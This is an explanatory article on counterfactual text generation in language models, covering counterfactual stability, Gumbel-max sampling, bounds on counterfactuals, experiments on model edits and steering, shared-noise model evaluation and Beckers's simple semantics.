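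They call the condition that excludes the first result counterfactual stability. Let $p_i$ be the old probability of the observed outcome $i$ and $p'_i$ its new one, and likewise for any other outcome $j$. Stability requires that

$$\text{if} \quad \frac{p'_i}{p_i} \ge \frac{p'_j}{p_j}, \quad \text{then} \quad P(\text{counterfactual outcome is } j \mid \text{observed outcome is } i) = 0.$$

The outcome may switch from $i$ to $j$ only if the probability of $j$ is multiplied by a larger factor than the probability of $i$. In the example, the factor is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so the outcome may switch from 2 to 4 but not from 2 to 3.

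No single order works for every change. The order *b*, *a*, *c* works in the four-row table, but suppose the probability of *b* falls from 0.6 to 0.2, *a* rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and *c* rises from 0.3 to 0.4. An original *a* means that $r$ was between 0.6 and 0.7. After the change, *c* covers everything above 0.6, so every original *a* would turn into *c*, even though *a* is now four times as likely as before and *c* only a third more likely.

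Oberst and Sontag prove that Gumbel-max sampling always satisfies the condition. The observed token $i$ had a higher total than $j$. Replacing the old probabilities with the new ones adds $\log(p'_i/p_i)$ to the total of $i$ and $\log(p'_j/p_j)$ to the total of $j$, while the noise stays the same. If the total of $i$ increases by at least as much as the total of $j$, it remains higher.

With only two possible tokens, every stable sampling rule gives the same counterfactual probabilities. Chatzi and colleagues give an example in which token A rises from a probability of 0.6 to 0.7 and token B falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Stability requires an original A to stay A. The extra 0.1 for A must therefore come from original Bs, so an original B turns into A with a probability of 0.1/0.4, or 25%.

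Stability also selects the second model in Beckers's example, since switching from prompt 1 to prompt 0 makes the answer 1 more likely. In this two-outcome case, stability implies monotonicity, an older assumption in epidemiology that if a treatment raises the chance of recovery, everyone who would have recovered without it also recovers with it.

### What stability leaves open

With three tokens, the answer is no longer certain. In the four-row table, the probability of *a* was multiplied by 0.4, that of *b* by 1 and that of *c* by 2.5. Under stability, an original *c* must therefore stay *c*, an original *b* can stay *b* or become *c*, and an original *a* can become any of the three. Both inverse transform orders and Gumbel-max satisfy these restrictions for this pair of distributions, but they still give different answers.

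One can work out exactly how much freedom is left. Each row below is an original token, each column is a counterfactual token, and each entry is the probability of the combination. The rows must add up to the old probabilities and the columns to the new ones. Once stability has filled in the zeros, only one number, $s$, is free:

| Original | becomes *a* | becomes *b* | becomes *c* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
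| *a* | 0.2 | 0.3 − *s* | *s* | 0.5 |
| *b* | 0 | *s* | 0.3 − *s* | 0.3 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |

Stability allows $s$ to take any value from 0 to 0.3. The order *a*, *b*, *c* gives 0, the order *b*, *a*, *c* gives 0.3, and Gumbel-max gives about 0.23. So the first two rows of the four-row table show the extremes, and the Gumbel-max row shows one value between them.

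If the original output is *a*, stability fixes the chance of keeping it at 40% but lets the chance of changing to *c* be anything from 0% to 60%. Without stability, the chance of keeping *a* could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, and the chance of changing to *c* anywhere from 0% to 100%. The probabilities alone still rule out keeping more than 40% of the original *a*s, because the edited model produces *a* only 20% of the time.

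Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models*, recommend reporting such bounds instead of a single answer when nobody knows the true mechanism. For models with hidden states that change over time, they calculated the lowest and highest possible values of the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an outcome wouldn't have occurred without its supposed cause.

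For one observed history, the probability of necessity was always above 0.85, so the choice of mechanism hardly mattered. For another, the lower bounds were close to 0. The bounds were loose without assumptions and much tighter under stability or a related condition. But the lower and upper bounds under stability did not meet, which showed that Gumbel-max is not the only stable mechanism, a question Oberst and Sontag had left open.

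Haugh and Singal also found that a naive estimate, which ignored the observed history, could fall outside the bounds. The fresh draw falls outside them here, because it keeps *a* only 20% of the time and stability requires 40%.

### Gumbel noise does not minimize change

Stability favors the original token, but it doesn't guarantee that Gumbel-max changes as little as possible. Ravfogel and colleagues encourage the impression of minimal change when they call a string and its counterfactual a minimal pair, meaning that the two differ only in the feature the intervention targets.

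In the example, the token stays the same in $0.4 + s$ of all draws, which is 63% with Gumbel-max and 40% with the order *a*, *b*, *c*. With fresh draws, it stays the same in 29%. No rule can exceed 70%, because each token can be kept at most as often as the smaller of its two probabilities, and these add up to 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7.

The edit moves a probability of 0.3 from *a* to *c* and leaves the probability of *b* unchanged. The smallest change would turn *a* directly into *c* in 0.3 of all texts. Gumbel-max does this in 0.23 of them. It also turns *a* into *b* in 0.07 and *b* into *c* in another 0.07, so some texts with *b* change even though the probability of *b* doesn't.

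For any one edit, it is easy to design a stable rule that reaches the maximum. The rule keeps the original token as often as the new probability allows and otherwise switches to a token that became more likely. But the best pairing depends on both distributions, and one set of noise can't always give the best pairing for several edits at once.

Suppose one version of a model chooses between *a* and *b* with equal odds, a second between *b* and *c*, and a third between *a* and *c*. For each pair of versions to give the same token as often as possible, the first must give *b* exactly when the second does and *a* exactly when the third does, and the second must give *c* exactly when the third does. If the first gives *b*, then the second gives *b*, so the third can't give *c* and must give *a*. But then the first must also give *a*, which is a contradiction.

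Gumbel noise avoids this but allows slightly more change. The sampler can draw the noise before anyone thinks of an edit, and reusing it gives consistent answers to every question about that draw.

### Gumbel noise and Thurstone's theory of choice

Ravfogel and colleagues give an argument for Gumbel noise specifically, starting from a theory of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. As in Gumbel-max sampling, each option has a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and the option with the highest total is chosen. The disturbances are independent and come from the same distribution. Thurstone used the normal distribution, but the theory doesn't require it.

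The softmax has a property that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce made into an axiom of choice in 1959: the relative odds of two options don't depend on what else is on offer. If "Paris" is 2.7 times as likely as "France", it stays so when "Europe" is no longer available. In 1977, John Yellott proved that a Thurstone model satisfies Luce's axiom for every subset of more than two options only if the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution. (With just two options, Gumbel noise with its sign reversed works equally well.)

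Ravfogel and colleagues apply this to language models. If tokens come from a Thurstone process with the logits as the fixed values, and the resulting probabilities are the softmax of the logits, then the noise must be Gumbel and every counterfactual has a definite probability.

The theorem is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that sampling is a Thurstone process. Inverse transform sampling fits the softmax probabilities just as well, but the argument excludes it by definition because it uses one random number for the whole vocabulary instead of an independent number for each token. Thurstone's theory was also meant to infer people's preferences from their choices between pairs of things, which gives no particular reason to think that each token in a model's vocabulary has its own disturbance.

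Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their use of Thurstone is "most concretely an appeal to precedent", and they also cite the simplicity, familiarity and stability of Gumbel-max. Gumbel-max also has the advantage of treating all tokens alike, so renumbering the vocabulary makes no difference. These are good reasons to start with Gumbel noise, but none of them is evidence about what a particular text would have been.

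The code that generated a text could help settle the answer. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* notes that PyTorch's default sampler for discrete choices implements Gumbel-max, so the Gumbel equations describe the program when that sampler is used. But the sampler can't be identified from the text alone, and whether its inner workings should count as part of the model is disputed.

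### Other stable rules

Ravfogel and colleagues cite *Learning Generalized Gumbel-Max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom and colleagues, 2021) as further evidence that Gumbel-max isn't the only stable rule. Researchers can look for an alternative that serves a particular goal, such as making an estimate as precise as possible. That alternative may produce different counterfactuals even when the probabilities are the same.

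Choosing a rule to suit a goal is harmless if the quantity of interest doesn't depend on the pairing. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* compares the average scores of two models, $R_m$ and $R_{m'}$, on the same questions. Sharing noise between the models doesn't change the expected difference in scores, but it does change how much the measured difference varies:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{separate}} = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}} + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_m, R_{m'}),$$

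where the covariance is the one under shared noise. If the models tend to succeed and fail together, shared noise gives a precise result from fewer samples. The evaluator is free to pick whichever sampling rule works best. But how often one model's answer beats the other's does depend on how the answers are paired, and collecting more data doesn't remove this dependence.

Beckers objects that Gumbel-max does more than stability requires. His example comes from Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026). Three outcomes, 0, 1 and 2, have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which change to 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The observed outcome was 1, which is now impossible. Stability allows a switch to either of the others. The new probabilities alone would give 40% for outcome 0 and 60% for outcome 2, but Gumbel-max gives 35% and 65%. Beckers argues that nothing in the observation justifies this shift toward outcome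 2.

The tilt comes from the race. Outcome 1 came first, so the noise can't have given either of the other two a very short wait. They were equally likely at first, so the observation rules out the same range of short waits for both. This leaves less chance of a lucky short wait, so the outcome with the higher new probability comes first more often.

Beckers instead proposes imposing stability directly, by removing every outcome it forbids from the new probabilities and rescaling the rest to add up to one. In the example with *a*, *b* and *c*, stability forbids nothing if the original was *a*, so the counterfactual probabilities are the same as for a fresh draw. If the original was *b*, the counterfactual is *b* with probability 0.3/0.8 and *c* with probability 0.5/0.8. If the original was *c*, the counterfactual is always *c*.

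This approach needs no assumption about noise, but its counterfactuals, taken together, no longer match the edited model's probabilities. Only an original *a* can have *a* as its counterfactual, and this happens 20% of the time. Across all originals, *a* therefore makes up only 10% of the counterfactuals, although the edited model produces it 20% of the time.

Haugh and Singal argue that stability suits some applications and not others, so researchers should justify it from knowledge of the subject. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge this argument. For language models, it is hard to say what that knowledge would be. Haugh and Singal also found cases in which stability permits counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

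### Stating the choice openly

If researchers can't use data to pick between the rules, they can still separate what they know from what they choose to assume. De Lara objects that the usual structural equations mix the two. Someone who edits an equation to express a different belief about Alice may accidentally change the predicted results of the trial, or may write a different equation that expresses the same belief.

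De Lara's alternative is to write down Alice's outcomes under all doses as one collection of random variables, $Y_t$ for every dose $t$. Experiments can determine the distribution of each $Y_t$ separately. How the variables depend on one another is the counterfactual assumption, and the analyst has to choose it. For numerical outcomes, De Lara separates the two parts as follows:

1. For each dose, find the increasing function $\psi(\cdot \mid t)$ that turns a standard normal variable into one with the distribution of outcomes at that dose. This uses only what experiments can show.
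2. Choose a collection of standard normal variables $E_t$, one for each dose, and decide how strongly they are correlated. This is the untestable part.
3. Set $Y_t = \psi(E_t \mid t)$.

If the correlation between doses 4 and 6 is 1, patients keep their rank and Alice's health would have been 6.9. If it is −1, the ranks are reversed and her health would have been 12.6. De Lara also tries a correlation that fades as the doses get further apart and is about 0.61 for these two, which gives a spread of answers for Alice with an average of 8.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. All three choices predict the same trial results, and a reader can see that they differ only in the correlation they assume.

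This recipe doesn't carry over neatly to tokens, because an increasing function needs ordered outcomes and tokens have no order except their index numbers. With a correlation of 1, the recipe becomes inverse transform sampling, so the result again depends on an arbitrary list. With a correlation of −1 and the order *a*, *b*, *c*, every original *a* would become *c*.

Researchers can still separate what the model determines from what they assume and what they choose. In the table with $s$, the totals are the model's own probabilities, which anyone with access to the model can check. The zeros come from assuming stability, and the value of $s$ remains a choice. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so researchers have to specify a rule that fills in the table, but they can report how much the result depends on that rule. In the example, an original *a* would have become *c* with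 a probability of 46% under Gumbel-max, and anywhere from 0% to 60% under the stable alternatives that match the edited model's probabilities.

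## What have experiments with shared noise found?

Most researchers who run these experiments use Gumbel-max sampling. That choice affects some of their results, such as how many words stay the same after an edit, but not others, such as a model's average score.

### Side effects of changing a model

Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to know whether common ways of changing a model leave unrelated text alone. They tested four, using GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta with 8 billion parameters:

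- Fact editing: MEMIT moved the Louvre to Rome in one copy of GPT2-XL and koalas to New Zealand in another. The researchers couldn't get it to work on Llama 3.
- Steering for honesty: steering means shifting a model's activations while it runs. They used an existing version of Llama 3 whose makers had shifted its attention activations to encourage truthful answers.
- Steering for gender: in both models, they transformed one layer's activations so that those for men's biographies had the same average and spread as those for women's. They fitted the transformation on 15,000 pairs of professors' biographies.
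- Instruction tuning: they compared Llama 3 with the version that Meta had trained further to follow instructions.

For each pair of models, they took the first five words of 500 random sentences from English Wikipedia and had the original model continue each one for up to 25 tokens. They then inferred the noise behind each continuation and used the same noise to generate a continuation from the changed model. Few Wikipedia sentences are related to the Louvre or koalas, so a precise edit should leave nearly all the continuations unchanged. They measured the difference by normalized edit distance, which is roughly the share of the text that changed.

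The two MEMIT edits did the least damage, with distances of 10% to 15%. In the paper's samples, the Louvre edit left four of five randomly chosen continuations identical to the originals and gave a film a different cast in the fifth. The koala edit also left four of the five unchanged. In the fifth, a species that GPT2-XL had placed in Mexico and Central America moved to Switzerland and northern Italy. This change looks related to the edit, which was also about where an animal lives.

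Gender steering sometimes changed the wrong details. In one of five sampled biographies from GPT2-XL, an education researcher in Chicago became a microbiologist in San Francisco but was still "he". None of the five counterfactuals called the professor "she", and one changed the original's "she" to "he". Five texts are too few to show how often this happens.

Not every change is harmful, since Ravfogel and colleagues note that instruction tuning sometimes corrected a factual error and sometimes replaced one invented fact with another. The result for honesty is also hard to attribute to steering alone. The steered model's name suggests that its makers started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3, so part of the distance may come from that earlier training.

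### The Louvre test

The Wikipedia test covers text that an edit should leave alone. To test text that the edit should change, the researchers gave 13 openings about the Louvre or Paris to GPT2-XL and kept 75 continuations that mentioned both. For each continuation, they generated one counterfactual from the model edited to place the Louvre in Rome. The Louvre was in Rome in 54.6% of the counterfactuals and still in Paris in the other 45.4%.

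In one original text, a man called Bernard le Gendre establishes the museum in Paris in 1308, while in the counterfactual, Pope Hadrian establishes it in Rome in 1108. In another example, "Koalas only live in one country: Australia" becomes "Koalas only live in one country: New Zealand", and the two texts differ from that point on.

Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the counterfactuals are not minimal, and attribute this to either side effects of the edit or misleading associations the model had already learned. Some of the extra changes could also be reasonable consequences. If the Louvre were in Rome, a pope would be more likely than a Frenchman to have founded it, just as the nurse would have worked on another ward if she had been a man. Without a causal model of the text, nobody can tell which changes are side effects.

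The 45.4% does not measure MEMIT's failure rate, for two reasons. Three of the 13 openings already mention Paris, as in "Paris is home to museums such as". The researchers also kept only originals that mentioned Paris, and the shared noise from those originals tends to favor that token.

An invented example shows how large this second effect could be. Suppose the model chooses only between Paris and Rome, and originally outputs Paris 70% of the time. With two options, under every stable rule, the probability that an original "Paris" stays "Paris" is the new probability of Paris divided by the old one. If 45.4% of the original "Paris" outputs stay the same, the edited model must output Paris in about 32% of fresh draws (0.454 × 0.7). The paper reports no fresh draws for comparison, so the true figure is unknown.

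### What an edit distance measures

Edit distance counts both the tokens that an edit changes directly and those that change only because an earlier token did. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that small differences accumulate quickly this way.

The indirect part can easily dominate. Say that an edit has a 1% chance of changing each token as long as the text so far is the same, and that everything after the first change is different. The expected share of changed tokens in a text of $L$ tokens is then

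$$1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} 0.99^{k}.$$

For the same edit, this comes to 12% for 25 tokens and 64% for 250 tokens. These figures are overestimates, because real texts sometimes converge again. But they show that an edit that directly changes about one token in a hundred could produce a distance of 10% to 15%, and that the result depends heavily on the 25-token limit.

The sampling rule also accounts for part of any edit distance, because different rules keep different shares of the original tokens even when the two models are the same.

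Comparing interventions is more reliable than interpreting each distance on its own, provided that the sampling rule, text length and original model are the same. MEMIT can therefore be compared with gender steering on GPT2-XL, but not with instruction tuning, which the researchers tested on different models. Feeding the original text to both the original and modified models and comparing their next-token probabilities at each position would isolate the direct effect. This needs no sampling rule, but it produces no counterfactual text.

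### Shared noise against fresh noise

Chatzi and colleagues compared shared noise with fresh draws. They began with a story about Captain Lyra, which Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote when asked for a fantasy story with a happy or a sad ending. They kept its first sentence but changed Lyra's name to Maeve, then let the model write the rest.

With fresh noise, the story departed from the original within a few words. With the original noise, the model repeated the whole next sentence before diverging. Lyra reaches for a treasure that vanishes, and she ends up alone, while Maeve wishes for her lost love, who comes back to her. The effects of other small changes varied widely. When the researchers renamed the ship, a rival captain defeats Lyra. When they deleted the word "trusty", the story stayed the same until its last few words.

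Chatzi and colleagues take the new ending as a sign that the model's probabilities are sensitive even to details that seem irrelevant. But the sensitivity needn't be large, because the prompt allowed either ending and one different token at the right point may have been enough to switch between them.

A larger test used 2,000 questions that people had put to chatbots. Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct answered each question. The researchers then made two altered versions of each answer, one by replacing a random token in the first half with another plausible token, and the other by doing the same in the second half. This gave 4,000 altered answers per model. For each, they regenerated everything after the replacement twice, once with the original noise and once with fresh noise.

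Reusing the original noise produced texts closer to the originals than different noise did, at every temperature tested. This was also true with top-k and top-p sampling, even though those cutoffs can break counterfactual stability. With either kind of noise, Llama's new texts stayed closer to its originals than Ministral's did to its own.

They repeated the test on Llama with inverse transform sampling. Reusing the random numbers again produced more similar texts than fresh draws did, but not as similar as with Gumbel-max. Reuse helps even with an arbitrary token order because, when the probabilities change only slightly, the boundaries between tokens barely move, and the same random number usually picks the same token.

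These results confirm that Gumbel noise preserves more of a text, as its stability suggests, but they can't show that the preserved text is what the model would have written. A program that simply copied the original answer would have an edit distance of zero without producing a counterfactual.

### Would this person have earned less?

Chatzi and colleagues also used shared noise to look for bias. They asked both models to invent census records and got 114 usable records from Llama and 158 from Ministral. Each record lists a person's attributes in a fixed order, with sex and race near the start and occupation, income and education at the end. They then changed a person's sex or race and regenerated the attributes that followed, using the original noise.

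They estimated both the total and the direct effect of sex on income. For the total effect, they regenerated everything after sex, so the person's occupation could change. For the direct effect, they kept every attribute listed before income, including occupation, and regenerated from income onward.

In Llama's records, men and women had the same median income. Yet most of the men would have earned the same or less if they had been women, and most of the women would have earned the same or more if they had been men. The total effect varied more from person to person than the direct effect. In Ministral's records, American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders would have had more education if they had belonged to any other race, and Asian Americans would have had less. If the Asian Americans had been Black, their occupations would have shifted from science and engineering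 toward the humanities. Llama's results for race were similar.

Some of these findings don't require shared noise. Given enough samples, fresh draws after the changed word would give the same average education and distribution of occupations. Only claims about what would have happened to particular people depend on how each original is paired with a counterfactual. Suppose half of the women earn $40,000 and half earn $60,000, and the model gives the same split when they become men. One pairing leaves every income unchanged, while another raises half of them and lowers the rest. The claim that *most* men would have earned the same or less therefore depends partly on Gumbel-max, but a difference in average incomes would not.

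### Giving two models the same luck

Shared noise has its clearest practical benefit in comparing models, which requires no claim about true counterfactuals. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* starts with an evaluator who compares two models without knowing that they are identical copies. Copies that share noise always give the same answer, whereas copies that draw their own noise sometimes differ, and the evaluator may need many answers to establish that neither is better.

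The benefit can extend to models that are merely similar. In a hypothetical example, one model answers a question with two possible answers correctly 60% of the time, and another does so 70% of the time. The expected difference between their scores is 10 percentage points whether the noise is separate or shared. With separate noise, the variance of the difference is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. With shared noise and a stable sampling rule, the better model is right whenever the weaker one is, so their scores differ only 10% of the time and the variance is 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09. The number of samples needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so shared noise reduces the number needed to a fifth.

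In practice, the number of samples that shared noise saves varies a lot. The researchers compared Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about computer science. With shared noise, they needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference with an error of about 0.034. For some very similar models, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a compressed copy of it, the saving reached 75%. For very different models there was essentially none. Among pairs of models from Alibaba's Qwen family, shared noise saved at least 10% of the samples for about 40% of pairs on the computer science questions, 61% on school math problems and 32% on programming problems.

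Multiple-choice questions are convenient for demonstrating shared noise, but the method is more useful for longer answers. When the answer is a single token, an evaluator with access to the model can read the probability of the right answer directly, which isn't possible with longer answers. The method also needs the models' next-token probabilities and a common vocabulary, so it suits a developer comparing versions of one model better than someone comparing rival products.

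### When the ranking changes

Many public rankings use win rates instead of average scores. A judge sees two models' answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Because win rates depend on how the answers are paired, shared noise can change the ranking.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* gives an example with three models and two questions, each of which has one good answer and one bad one. A model wins when its answer is good and its opponent's is bad. The win rates are averages over both questions and both opponents:

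| Model | Good answers to question 1 | Good answers to question 2 | Average | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 70% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| B | 48% | 90% | 69% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| C | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model A gives the most good answers, but it ranks last with separate noise. All three models perform almost equally well on the first question, so they often beat one another by luck, and B and C get slightly more of these lucky wins. With shared noise, the weaker model on a question never wins, and A ranks first.

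The disagreement comes from counting wins and ignoring losses. With only two possible answers, a model's wins minus its losses against an opponent is the same under separate and shared noise, so ranking by that difference gives A, C, B in both cases. The difference can differ between separate and shared noise when answers can vary in quality by more than one step.

The researchers also ranked real models on 500 chatbot questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. They repeated each comparison with ten sets of noise. With separate noise, the 8-billion-parameter Llama tied for first place with a copy compressed to 8 bits per weight. With shared noise, their answers tied more often, and the uncompressed model ranked first alone, with a win rate of 36.7% against the copy's 35.6%.

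The results with shared noise don't show that compression consistently makes a model worse. In the Qwen family, a similar tie for second place became a small lead for the compressed copy. A Mistral model that had tied with two compressed copies of itself fell behind both.

A person who tries two chatbots gives each its own noise, so the win rate with separate noise describes what that person can expect to see. The win rate with shared noise describes pairs of answers that arise only under a particular sampling rule. These are different quantities, and neither is a more precise measurement of the other. The paper therefore goes too far in suggesting that an apparent advantage under separate noise may not be genuine.

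### Rewriting student essays

*Gumbel Machine* uses shared noise to try to produce a version of a student's text that would earn a different score on one criterion, such as organization, but otherwise stay close to the original. Teachers often show students a model essay, which may look nothing like the student's own.

The researchers used two collections of scored student writing, one of short summaries by students in grades 3 to 12 and one of essays by university students learning English. They trained Llama 3.1 8B first to imitate student writing and then to prefer texts with the requested score over texts with another score. They then inferred noise from a student's text and replayed it while the model wrote a new version of that text.

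Similarity in the table below is one minus the normalized edit distance. Validity is the agreement between the score the researchers requested and the score a trained grading model gave, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Summaries: similarity | Summaries: validity | Essays: similarity | Essays: validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
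| Prompt and replayed noise | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Prompt and both training steps | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The full method beats a plain prompt on both measures, but nearly all the gain in validity comes from the training. The noise increases similarity, with little loss of validity for summaries. For essays, it more than doubles similarity but lowers validity by a third. When the researchers combined the noise with only the first training step, the model mostly reproduced the student's text with its original faults, so similarity on the summaries rose to 0.80 and validity fell to about zero.

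Replayed noise also works much better when the prompt includes the text that the output is supposed to resemble. With the noise at full strength and no training, similarity on the summaries averaged 0.61 when the student's text was in the prompt and 0.33 when it wasn't. The 0.33 is hardly better than the score from a plain prompt without replayed noise.

In the main experiments, the researchers multiplied the noise by 0.1 for summaries and 0.05 for essays. Maximizing $\ell + 0.1\,U$ is the same as maximizing $\ell/0.1 + U$, so multiplying the noise by 0.1 is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 0.1. At that temperature the model nearly always picks the most probable token, and the noise changes the choice mainly when the top tokens are almost equally likely. The researchers inferred the noise at a temperature of 1, so the result isn't the counterfactual that the Gumbel-max causal model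 defines. This hardly matters for a teaching aid, because a rewrite can be useful whether or not anyone would have written it.

Four experienced English teachers each compared 50 pairs of rewrites. Each pair had one rewrite from the full method and one from a plain prompt that asked for minimal edits, and the grading model scored the two about equally. When the teachers saw a difference in similarity, they found the full method's rewrite closer to the student's text 62% of the time. They saw no clear difference in usefulness overall. They preferred the full method's rewrite in 75% of the cases where they had judged it closer and had a preference, but that figure excludes the cases where they had judged the plain prompt's rewrite closer.

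The correlation between the teachers' similarity ratings and edit distance was 0.48, so the number of changed characters is only a moderate guide to how similar two texts seem to a reader.

The researchers also tested prompting alone on two newer Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On summaries, the full method with Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B scored 0.58 for similarity and 0.57 for validity, while the Sonnet prompt with the highest similarity scored 0.55 for similarity and 0.43 for validity. On essays, Sonnet's best validity score was 0.48, which was higher than the full method's score with either Llama or Qwen.

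No model in these experiments has more than 8 billion parameters, and the newest are Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, both from 2025. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* tested Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, so the model didn't write out its reasoning before answering. Thinking mode would have made the texts much longer, giving two runs many more chances to diverge before reaching an answer.

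## Should a counterfactual reuse the random draw at all?

Suppose someone asks a language model for its favorite color, and it replies "Blue". To find out what it would have replied to a question about its favorite food, Beckers recommends the obvious method, which is to ask it. He calls this the simple semantics and writes it as

$$P^*(Y^* = y^* \mid Y = y,\ X = x,\ X^* = x^*) = P(Y = y^* \mid X = x^*).$$

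Here $x$ and $y$ are the actual prompt and output, and asterisks mark the counterfactual ones. The left side is the probability that the output would have been $y^*$ if the prompt had been $x^*$, given that $x$ actually produced $y$. The right side is the ordinary probability of getting $y^*$ from $x^*$. It doesn't depend on the original prompt or output, so there is no noise to recover. Anyone who can use a model can sample its counterfactuals, even if the owner keeps the weights and the sampler secret.

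Beckers grants that the formula's convenience is no reason to believe it. He derives the formula from a general theory of counterfactuals in systems that involve chance.

### Causal models with chance built in

In a structural equation model, all the chance sits in the noise variables. A nondeterministic causal model can do without them. It consists of variables, a graph without loops that shows which variables cause which, and a probability distribution for each variable given its parents. The probability of a full set of values is the product

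$$P(V) = \prod_{X \in V} P(X \mid PA_X).$$

Beckers introduced these models in *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2024). One of his examples is a patient with a condition that is always fatal without treatment and sometimes fatal with it. She went untreated and died. A structural equation model has to contain a fact about whether treatment would have saved her, even if nobody can discover it. In Beckers's model, she might or might not have recovered with treatment, and no further fact determines which.

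His procedure for computing a counterfactual is:

1. For each variable, look up the values its parents actually had. Given those values, the variable now takes its actual value with probability 1.
2. For every other combination of parent values, leave the probabilities as they were.
3. Make the change and compute the outcome.

The actual outcome therefore tells us what the actual causes led to, and nothing about what other causes would have led to.

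Under this rule, if Alice flipped a coin and it landed heads, then it is certain that the coin would have landed heads if she had flipped it. Barbero's rival logic leaves the result open, but Beckers objects that Barbero has confused a counterfactual about this flip with a prediction about another one. For the same reason, the simple semantics applies only to prompts that differ from the actual one. Running a model again on the same prompt doesn't show what it would have written the first time. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) suggests that Beckers's counterfactuals may be closer to Lewis's, because they concern worlds that differ from the actual one only in making the supposition true.

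### Why a new prompt leaves nothing to carry over

To apply the rule to a language model, Beckers represents the prompt and each token as variables. The parents of a token are all the tokens before it, including those of the prompt. If the prompt changes, every generated token has a combination of parent values that never occurred. Step 1 of the procedure then has no effect on the new text, and step 2 leaves the model's usual probabilities in place. If the new prompt has $l$ tokens and the text can have up to $k$, the probability of a continuation is

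$$\prod_{i=l+1}^{k} P(t^*_i \mid t^*_1, \dots, t^*_{i-1}),$$

which is its probability in an ordinary run. This is Beckers's Theorem 2. Even if the reply about food also began with "My favorite", the next word would still follow a different question, so the draw that produced "color" would have no bearing on it.

The result depends on a language model reading the whole text before each token. Oberst and Sontag modeled hospital patients with a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the treatment. If a patient's imagined history reached the same state and treatment as the real history at the same moment, then under Beckers's rule the imagined next state would certainly match the real one.

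For changes of prompt, then, Pearl's three levels give the same numbers, but Beckers warns that the claims still differ in meaning. Suppose we observe that the model answers "pizza" in half of all runs on the food question. The counterfactual claim is about a particular occasion when somebody asked about color, and says that if they had asked about food instead, the model would have had a 50% chance of saying "pizza". Beckers regards it as a discovery that we can use the observed frequency as the counterfactual probability.

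### A separate draw for every prompt

The simple semantics can also be described in terms of noise. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), Beckers proves that his rule gives the same answers to the usual questions as a structural equation model with a separate, independent noise variable for each combination of parent values. In a language model, this would mean that the reply to every possible prompt was fixed in advance, and that seeing one reply revealed nothing about the others.

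This makes the simple semantics look like one more choice among mechanisms that produce the same probabilities. In Beckers's tiny model with one-digit prompts and answers, two such mechanisms give opposite counterfactual answers with certainty, while independent noise gives 50%. Beckers accepts that his theory is a special case of Pearl's, but he argues that the choice isn't arbitrary, because a dependence between the replies to different prompts would have to correspond to something real.

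A long dispute between Pearl and Dawid underlies this question. Pearl assumes that one can always add hidden variables to a model until nothing in it is left to chance. Dawid replies that such variables often don't exist, and that counterfactuals are then meaningless. Beckers agrees with Dawid that the variables often don't exist but thinks, like Pearl, that counterfactuals still have a meaning.

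Beckers argues that the hidden variables can be missing even in a deterministic world. Suppose a machine pays as many dollars as a die shows, and a roll has no details beyond its number. Our model records only whether the die shows a six, so if it doesn't, the payout could be anything from $1 to $5. A hidden variable with five values could settle which, but Beckers requires every combination of values to make sense. The variable would therefore also need five possible values when the die shows a six, and nothing about a roll of six could distinguish them.

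He also points out that others, including Dawid himself, have assumed the same independence. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil did so in 2025 in an example about Russian roulette. In their example, a person must spin and fire either a six-chamber gun or a seven-chamber gun, each loaded with one bullet, and what happens with one gun is no evidence about what would have happened with the other.

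Beckers's account requires the model to be causally complete, meaning that it leaves out no real cause that would make a difference to a variable once we know its parents. Otherwise its counterfactuals are at best partial. He thinks language models can meet this condition because people built them.

### Two readings of the sampler

Because most computers can't draw truly random numbers, they use a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed procedure that turns a seed, such as the time of day, into a sequence that looks random. Anyone who knew the seed could work out every token in advance.

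Beckers therefore distinguishes two ways to interpret a language model. The literal interpretation counts the random number generator, its seed and the sampling rule as part of the model, which makes it deterministic, so Pearl's standard theory applies. Under the interpretation its makers intended, the model draws each token truly at random from its output probabilities, and the simple semantics follows.

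Beckers argues for the intended reading with an example. If the seed is the time of execution, then on the literal reading, the output for a different prompt on Tuesday may have nothing in common with the output for that same prompt on Wednesday, even though the day is irrelevant. Computer scientists usually interpret programs that involve chance by their probabilities and ignore how a machine produces the draws, and Beckers wants to treat language models the same way.

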